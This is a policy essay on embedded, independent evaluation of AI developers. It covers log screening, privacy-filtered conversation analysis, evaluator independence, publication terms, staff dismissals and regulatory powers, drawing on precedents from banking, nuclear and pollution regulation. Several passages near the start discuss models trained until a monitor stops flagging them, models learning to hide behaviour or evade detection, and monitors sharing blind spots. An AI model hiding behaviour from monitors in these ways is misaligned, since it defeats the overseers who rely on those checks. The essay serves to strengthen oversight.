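The inspection team should be careful about sharing its screening results. In 2016, FINRA began to send firms reports of the layering alerts that involved them, and a year later such alerts had fallen by 82%. Cook presented this as a success, and it probably was, since some firms hadn't known that they were handling part of a manipulative strategy. But alerts would also fall if traders learned how to avoid them. The risk is greater with AI because a developer could train a model until the screen stopped flagging it, and the model might have learned only to hide the behaviour. The team could tell the developer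 about particular problems while keeping some of its tests secret.

### Testing the screen

FINRA's developers could check an old rule-based pattern by comparing its code with the rule, but a neural network has no written rule to compare. C.K. Chow, who led the project's data scientists, listed this among the main challenges, along with a shortage of known cases of manipulation. His team sometimes constructed cases when it had too few real ones.

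Evaluators can measure the sensitivity of a screen, or of a human reader, by planting cases in the records. If the screen flags 45 of 50 planted cases, its true sensitivity is probably between 78% and 97%. This test is far more informative than the 3,000 clean records in the worked example, which could not rule out a sensitivity of 8%. The evaluators should keep adding new kinds of planted cases, and should put them in a copy of the logs to keep them out of the model's training data.

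A second screen is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the company's own monitor. If both use the same AI model, they may miss the same trick. Evaluators should test their screen on cases that got past the company's monitor. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI would be a good source of such cases.

A model from another developer would help keep the errors different, as would simple rules that don't depend on a language model. If future models learn to evade detection, a risk METR raised in June 2026, their written reasoning will become less reliable evidence. A rule that checks which web addresses an agent contacted would still work if the network records were accurate.

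### Screening through a privacy filter

People can't always read the records that a screen flags. Conversations with customers may contain medical details or business secrets, and a company may refuse to show them to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company tried to get around this by letting three outside groups study its users' conversations without reading any. The groups were METR and university laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

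The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without human readers. A researcher writes a question, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers it for each conversation. The software clusters similar answers, and Claude describes each cluster. The researcher sees the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster. For multiple-choice questions, the software counts the answers.

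The method let outsiders ask questions that Anthropic had not chosen. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people were delegating consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR used Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. It checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study and found that the two were correlated. Anthropic limited its review to privacy, confidential information, material that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy, and the groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company.

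An inspector could use such summaries to test a company's broad claims about how people use its models, or to find uses that nobody had mentioned. She could not open a conversation to check Claude's description of it. Anthropic acknowledges that badly worded questions can produce misleading categories and that these errors are hard to catch. It had the groups first try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

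Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains why the summaries are a poor measure of how common a harm is. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will usually name something, however small. The tool's instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the group the tool had put them in, but those tests covered only the topics of conversations, not judgements about how Claude had behaved. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option and using fixed categories to estimate how common something is.

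Rare problems may disappear from the summaries. A fault that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would affect about 25 of the 250,000. To protect privacy, the tool drops groups below a minimum size or merges them with others, so those 25 might never appear as a separate group.

Anthropic also kept control of several steps. Its staff ran the tool, checked every group of open-ended answers, and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of them, giving reasons each time. They also removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had misled Claude. The safety edits concerned how users had got around Anthropic's safeguards. Keeping such details from the public makes sense, but a safety inspector would particularly want to see them. The researchers also had to trust Anthropic to draw the samples properly. An outside team at Imperial College London tried to identify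 users from the results and failed, which is good evidence that the filter protects privacy but doesn't show much about whether the summaries are accurate.

An inspector could test the tool's accuracy without reading anyone's conversations if the company let her add invented ones to the sample. She would know what they contained and could ask the company to report how the tool classified each one. She would still have to trust that report or watch the staff produce it.

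The study did not cover business customers, developers who build on Claude through its programming interface, or Anthropic's own use of its models. Records of internal agents should contain much less private information about customers, so there is less reason to filter them before an embedded team sees them. The team could screen them all and open the ones that looked suspicious.

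## Independence, publication and legal power

An embedded team with complete logs and good screening software could still write a report that is too gentle. The company may have chosen the team, may pay it, and may decide whether it comes back next year. The company may also have the right to remove passages from the report before publication.

### Appointment, payment and repeat business

A company that chooses its own inspector can get a favourable report without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten firms are qualified to do the work and some are stricter than others. If the company hires the mildest, it will get a mild report even though the inspectors believe every word of it. Anthropic (2026), in the *Advanced AI Framework* it published in June, called this risk "evaluator shopping". Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns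 about independence, as CNA reports. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of a team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

Repeat business adds a second pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years. If a harsh report raises her chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs her about $2 million in expected profit. She may never do this calculation, but she will probably notice which colleagues keep their clients.

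Public agencies can face the same pressure. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could switch supervisors by changing their type of charter. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its charter and came under the office's supervision. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Fees from nuclear plants also fund most of the NRC's budget, but the plants can't switch regulators, so the fees give the NRC much less reason to please them.

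An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that this affected its *Frontier Risk Report* on agents at four companies. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but METR needs developers' permission to study unreleased models, and it has fewer alternatives to a company like Anthropic than the company has to METR.

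### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, 240 kept the old arrangement. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

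- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which suggests that they knew what number their clients wanted.

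The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems during the experiment and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

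The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. The rechecks probably mattered a great deal. Suppose someone rechecks 20% of the reports by the evaluator who gains $2 million from a soft one, and always recognises a false report. Her incentive disappears if exposure costs her at least $10 million, perhaps because she loses her licence to audit anyone.

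AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas a technician can measure a chimney again and compare the numbers. But much of an evaluator's work can be rechecked. A second team could read the same random sample of rollouts, repeat an attack on a monitor, or confirm that the first team examined the changes it marked as reviewed.

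Anthropic's June framework suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment also needs a pool of evaluators, but METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and few other organisations could do the same work. If there were only three or four candidates, a developer would soon know them all, though it still couldn't choose the most lenient one.

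### How supervisors become captured

An inspector is captured when she comes to serve the interests of the company she inspects, or to see things as it does. Resident inspectors are especially vulnerable to this because they work alongside the company's staff every day, depend on them for explanations, and may have few colleagues of their own nearby.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed. He described a culture of deference to banks, in which examiners looked for consensus and hesitated to speak up. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." This was one person's remark, but Beim thought excessive deference was a general problem.

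The New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had hired to examine Goldman Sachs, in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy before they fired her. She had secretly recorded dozens of hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied that it fired her because of the finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. In a 1987 report titled *NRC Coziness with Industry*, a congressional subcommittee accused the NRC of failing to keep the nuclear industry at arm's length.

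Agencies use three main remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Rotation** moves an inspector to another site before she gets too comfortable. The NRC has traditionally limited residents to seven years at one plant, while the New York Fed's limit in 2014 was five years with one firm. Some of the best evidence comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), which studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers. As a reassignment approached, officers' reports on their borrowers became more accurate and contained more bad news. The officers apparently preferred to report problems themselves rather than let a successor discover them. Loan officers are not public inspectors, but an inspector who has overlooked something has a similar reason to worry that her successor will find it.

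A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the site. At San Onofre, an inexperienced inspector missed problems that experts later thought he should have caught. An embedded team of six could replace two people at a time. The newcomers would question old assumptions, and the other four would still remember why the team had made them.

**Cooling-off periods** stop an inspector from going straight to work for a company she has inspected, since she might go easy on a future employer. American law imposes a one-year wait on senior bank examiners. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found little sign that American bank regulators traded leniency for jobs. More of them left for the industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring people who understood demanding rules. This evidence is indirect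 and doesn't rule out such trades in individual cases. A short cooling-off period guards against the worst cases with little downside, but a long one would discourage good candidates.

In AI, the same few hundred people move between developers and evaluators. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had come from bodies that test models, Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak from the UK's AI Security Institute. A strict ban on movement would deprive evaluators of the people who best understand how developers work. A short ban on inspecting a former employer, or on joining a company one has just inspected, would do less damage.

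**Reviews by other supervisors, or across several firms**, let an agency notice when one team has become lenient. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the supervisors control. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. The study linked the leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources, but found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking.

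This supports having a second inspector, because the first may be lenient toward a company for reasons that seem good to her, even though she is unlikely to be corrupt. If two evaluators examined the same training run at OpenAI without seeing each other's conclusions, a large disagreement would at least show outsiders where to look. METR's work with four developers could make such comparisons possible, but METR avoided highlighting them in its pilot.

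### Who pays the evaluators of 2026

METR largely avoids payment from the companies it assesses. According to its list of updates, it announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, CNBC reports. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. Donors have less reason than a developer to want a comforting report about a particular model, though they have interests of their own.

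Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses.

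Accenture had revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. In one sense that makes it more independent than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. But the executives and teams responsible for the partnership can still lose a great deal if it ends. Accountancy faced this problem in the Enron scandal. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to the public companies they audit.

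Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture conflicts with principles that Anthropic itself has written. In its October update, Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its June framework proposed government money or a common fund that developers would pay into without choosing the recipients. In September, Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent and no settled system existed. That is a fair reason to start with direct payments, but it becomes weaker with each year they continue, since Anthropic and its competitors could set up a common fund without waiting for a law.

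A different conflict of interest arises if a company tries to buy its assessor. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring the interpretability firm Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the founders and investors of a firm in that position know that a harsh public finding could affect a future offer.

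Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that being unpaid is not enough and that an auditor also has to know an unfavourable report won't drive away its business. METR took some of that risk in May, when it publicly concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR its deepest access five months later, but one case can't show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major release.

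### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators working with the same company in the same year had very different publication rights.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

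The agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* had been better in one respect, because none of the four developers had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before planned publication and made small corrections and additions in response. However, each company could withhold or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

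The companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. METR offered this option partly to preserve good relations, and it may have persuaded cautious companies to take part. But silent exits make the published results harder to interpret. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave silently, readers see one company in eight with a serious problem, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers of METR's report know about the four companies that stayed, but they can't know whether a fifth began the process and left.

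Developers and outsiders bargained hard that autumn over publication terms for embedded work. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in them. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

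Under those terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. UA.News reports that METR can describe what kind of information is missing and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence supporting those conclusions.

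| Evaluation | Company's power over publication | What readers can learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR could describe the review and its limits |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | No approval of the report; each company could withhold its own information or leave silently | METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
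| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact a broad public summary | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | No veto; narrow redactions | METR can publicly dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable; limits on statements from staff | Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

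Publication terms did not improve steadily over the year. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR had already negotiated a public report without such a right. Until a law or common standard fixes the terms, a new contract can omit rights granted in an earlier one.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as missing paragraphs. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than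 two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two without an evaluator who could read the private version and publish a comment on it.

A right to complain about a redaction leaves open whether the redaction was justified. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, argues that contested redactions need an adjudicator and that companies should file an unredacted version with a regulator. The regulator could then check whether a passage about "architecture" contained a trade secret, an embarrassing risk, or both.

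### When the evidence is what an employee said

Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a good argument for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken, know only half of a story or have a grudge, and a published rumour about a safety failure could do lasting harm. Journalists also look for a second source. But the rule is hardest to satisfy for facts that were never recorded. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager ordered the team to ignore a type of alarm for a week. If the order was verbal and the alarms left no record, Apollo has only her word. If OpenAI declines to attest, readers learn that something is missing but not that staff ignored alarms. Asking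 for the attestation may also reveal that somebody talked, and if the list of approved contacts is short, the company might easily guess who.

The dispute over three OpenAI employees made this problem more serious. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed them, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

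The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the internal design of its models. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, denied giving any confidential information to The Information. OpenAI dismissed all three a week after the meetings.

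OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the company would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes, that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that contracts with new assessors were almost ready. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal for such conversations, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

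The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni had written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

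Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email as the reason. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the public has no clear explanation of what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its designs. But the effect on evaluators depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right, and Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. His claim is plausible, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague dismissed will tend to avoid talking to outsiders at all.

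This fear could keep evidence from an embedded team. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem, and each has a 30% chance of telling the evaluators. If they decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one speaks. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that figure drops to 40%. In practice it may fall further, because a frightening event affects everyone at once and their decisions are no longer independent.

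The dispute also concerned a category of information that Anthropic withholds from METR. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic asks its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. This supports the reports that the limit applies to METR's access as well as to what it may publish. An engineer who believed that a new architecture would make a model impossible to monitor would have to explain her concern to METR without describing the architecture.

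Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. The rules could name the evaluators, the approved channels and the few forbidden subjects, and promise that the company won't punish good-faith mistakes. They would also protect the company, since staff with an easy approved channel would have less reason to use Signal. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists.

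The law offers employees who speak to evaluators only partial protection. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who disclose a serious danger if they report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not list private nonprofits among those recipients, even if their evaluators work in the company's offices.

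### What the law can compel

If a developer refuses to give a voluntary evaluator a document, she can complain, publish the refusal if her contract permits it, or leave. Public authorities sometimes have stronger options.

**The European Union** has the strongest powers to demand information about general-purpose AI models. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

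These articles provide for access on request, but not for resident inspectors or a fixed schedule of audits. They focus on the model and its documentation, so they would not obviously entitle an expert to attend meetings or read a company's internal messages. The Act governs models that companies place on the European market, so it is less certain that it applies to a model used only inside an American laboratory.

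Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 permits fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine developers for giving misleading information or refusing access, as well as for breaking the main rules. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

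**American states** have moved ahead of Congress. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, and it includes an annual audit by an independent third party. The California and New York laws rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports, so the Illinois measure is the more likely model for the audit. The audit would be periodic, with no inspectors resident at the company. Khan points out that it would test whether a company follows its own framework. It would not test whether the company's public reports are complete or its redactions fair.

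Fines under state laws of this kind can be small for such large companies; SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. By the earlier reasoning about deterrence, a fine that size would do little by itself to discourage a violation that might earn a developer many millions, even if evaluators always caught it.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment, neither of which creates resident inspectors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI systems meet safety criteria. The policy nonprofit Fathom developed the general idea, in which a government licenses the verifiers and developers choose whether to seek verification. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 also offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which they would have lost along with their certificate.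 AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which can help the public find out who is qualified but doesn't oblige any developer to let an auditor in.

The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed verification organisations into federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It was still a bill in October, so it gave nobody a right of access and attached no consequences to a finding. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would help only if the government was willing to revoke licences and developers could not hire the most lenient licensed firm.

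**The White House Accord** of 29 September is a voluntary, one-page agreement. The signatories promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but each company chooses its own and negotiates the terms. The accord doesn't provide for resident inspectors or a public right of access, and it sets no automatic consequences for a bad finding. President Trump called it "morally binding". It has had some influence, as ITPro reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. The Federal Trade Commission could also bring a deception case against a company that publicly claims to have independent oversight and doesn't, but it isn't required to.

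Courts can compel far more disclosure than an embedded evaluator can, but usually only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he accused it of building a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures or oversight. ITPro reports that he cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal documents and its employees to testify under oath. Litigation may also make companies more nervous about embedded evaluation, because an evaluator's frank report could become evidence against them.

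The companies' proposals differ most over whether an evaluation should be able to stop a model. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal centre would have to evaluate powerful models before release, but it could not block them, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Under the stronger options in Anthropic's framework, an agency could seek fines, prohibit a developer from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To limit the agency's discretion, lawmakers could make it go to court first or let it act only on specified violations. These would include giving an independent evaluator too little time or access, so a company that obstructed its evaluators could be barred from deploying its next model.

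None of the embedded teams has a power like that today, but in Europe a published finding could lead to official action. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and order changes. An embedded evaluator at an American company could start that process if her contract let her publish enough for the panel to recognise the risk.

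## What happened where inspectors were present

Embedded teams at AI developers are too new to show whether they prevent harm, so the evidence has to come from older industries. Economists have measured what inspection changed in workplaces, factories and banks, and official inquiries have examined failures at companies that inspectors already knew well.

### Random safety inspections in California

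Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. If the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others, the inspectors may just have picked dangerous ones. But California's safety inspectors also visited some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but didn't get one (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012).

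Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The team found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival. Costs fell more than injuries did, so the remaining injuries may have been less serious, though a few very expensive claims can greatly change the cost figure.

This is good evidence that inspection can reduce harm, because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. But the study compared an inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show what an inspector would add by staying for a year. Workplace hazards are also relatively easy to recognise and fix. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and the employer can fit one that afternoon.

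### Doubling inspections in India

More inspection achieved much less in India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with an environmental regulator, that doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Some of these might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, who bore most of the costs of regulation. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in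 the group with random visits as in the ordinary group.

Duflo and colleagues then used a model of the regulator and the plants to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted.

The earlier argument for making some choices at random still holds, but an AI evaluation team that chose all its reviews at random would probably waste much of its time.

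### More and less supervision of banks

Bank supervisors are not assigned at random, so *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses differences between Federal Reserve districts to study their effect. The Federal Reserve supervises banks by district, and the largest banks in each district get extra attention. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might rank much lower in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, a top-five bank gets 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size outside the top five.

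The banks that received more supervisory attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They grew as fast as the other banks and were as profitable. The comparison controls for size, complexity and risk, but a bank that is prominent in its district may differ in ways the data don't show, such as being more careful of its local reputation.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a region that lost most of its supervisors. In the 1980s, the federal agency that oversaw savings and loans (lenders that took deposits and mostly made mortgages) moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. According to the trade magazine Bank Director, 37 of the 48 supervision employees left instead of moving. Two field agents remained to cover almost 500 institutions.

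The institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because insolvent institutions stayed open longer. In 1986 the agency sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations. An earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), found that the extra risk taking then stopped.

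That reversal makes the result more convincing, since lenders who were just more reckless than those elsewhere would probably have kept taking risks. However, the price of oil also collapsed in 1986 and damaged the Texan economy, which may by itself have ended some of the risk taking. The study also covers the loss of nearly all supervision, so it doesn't show how much a team of six would gain by growing to twelve.

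Other research suggests that what supervisors do with their findings matters. Liberty Street Economics summarises a study by Delis and colleagues in which banks took less risk after supervisors brought public enforcement actions against them.

### Davis-Besse: seen but not examined

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked out and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was still holding in the high-pressure water.

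The plant had resident inspectors, and one of them had seen a sign of the damage about two years earlier. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the resident inspector saw during the refuelling outage of 2000.

The inspector had some reason to see the deposits as a cleaning problem rather than a cause for alarm. In 1993 the nuclear industry had considered this kind of corrosion and thought it unlikely, because staff would notice a leak before it did much damage. The NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Only two similar cases had occurred, both in 1987.

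An NRC task force later judged the damage preventable. It found that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience at other plants, and that the NRC had not put together information it already had. The task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, and a team of senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, the operator accepted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the reactor was safe to keep running.

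More hours on site would have helped little, because the inspector had already seen the rust. The NRC needed someone who doubted the 1993 assumption and asked where so much rust could have come from. A second inspector who shared the assumption would probably have passed over the same picture.

### The London Whale: planned examinations that never happened

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. It lost more than $6 billion in 2012, and the press called the trader responsible the "London Whale".

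The New York Fed and the OCC both had dedicated teams at JPMorgan, and inspectors general later investigated both agencies' supervision. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), found that the New York Fed's continuous monitoring had partly worked. Its staff identified risks in trading by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office and planned examinations for 2008 and 2010. A separate Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009, but none of the three examinations took place.

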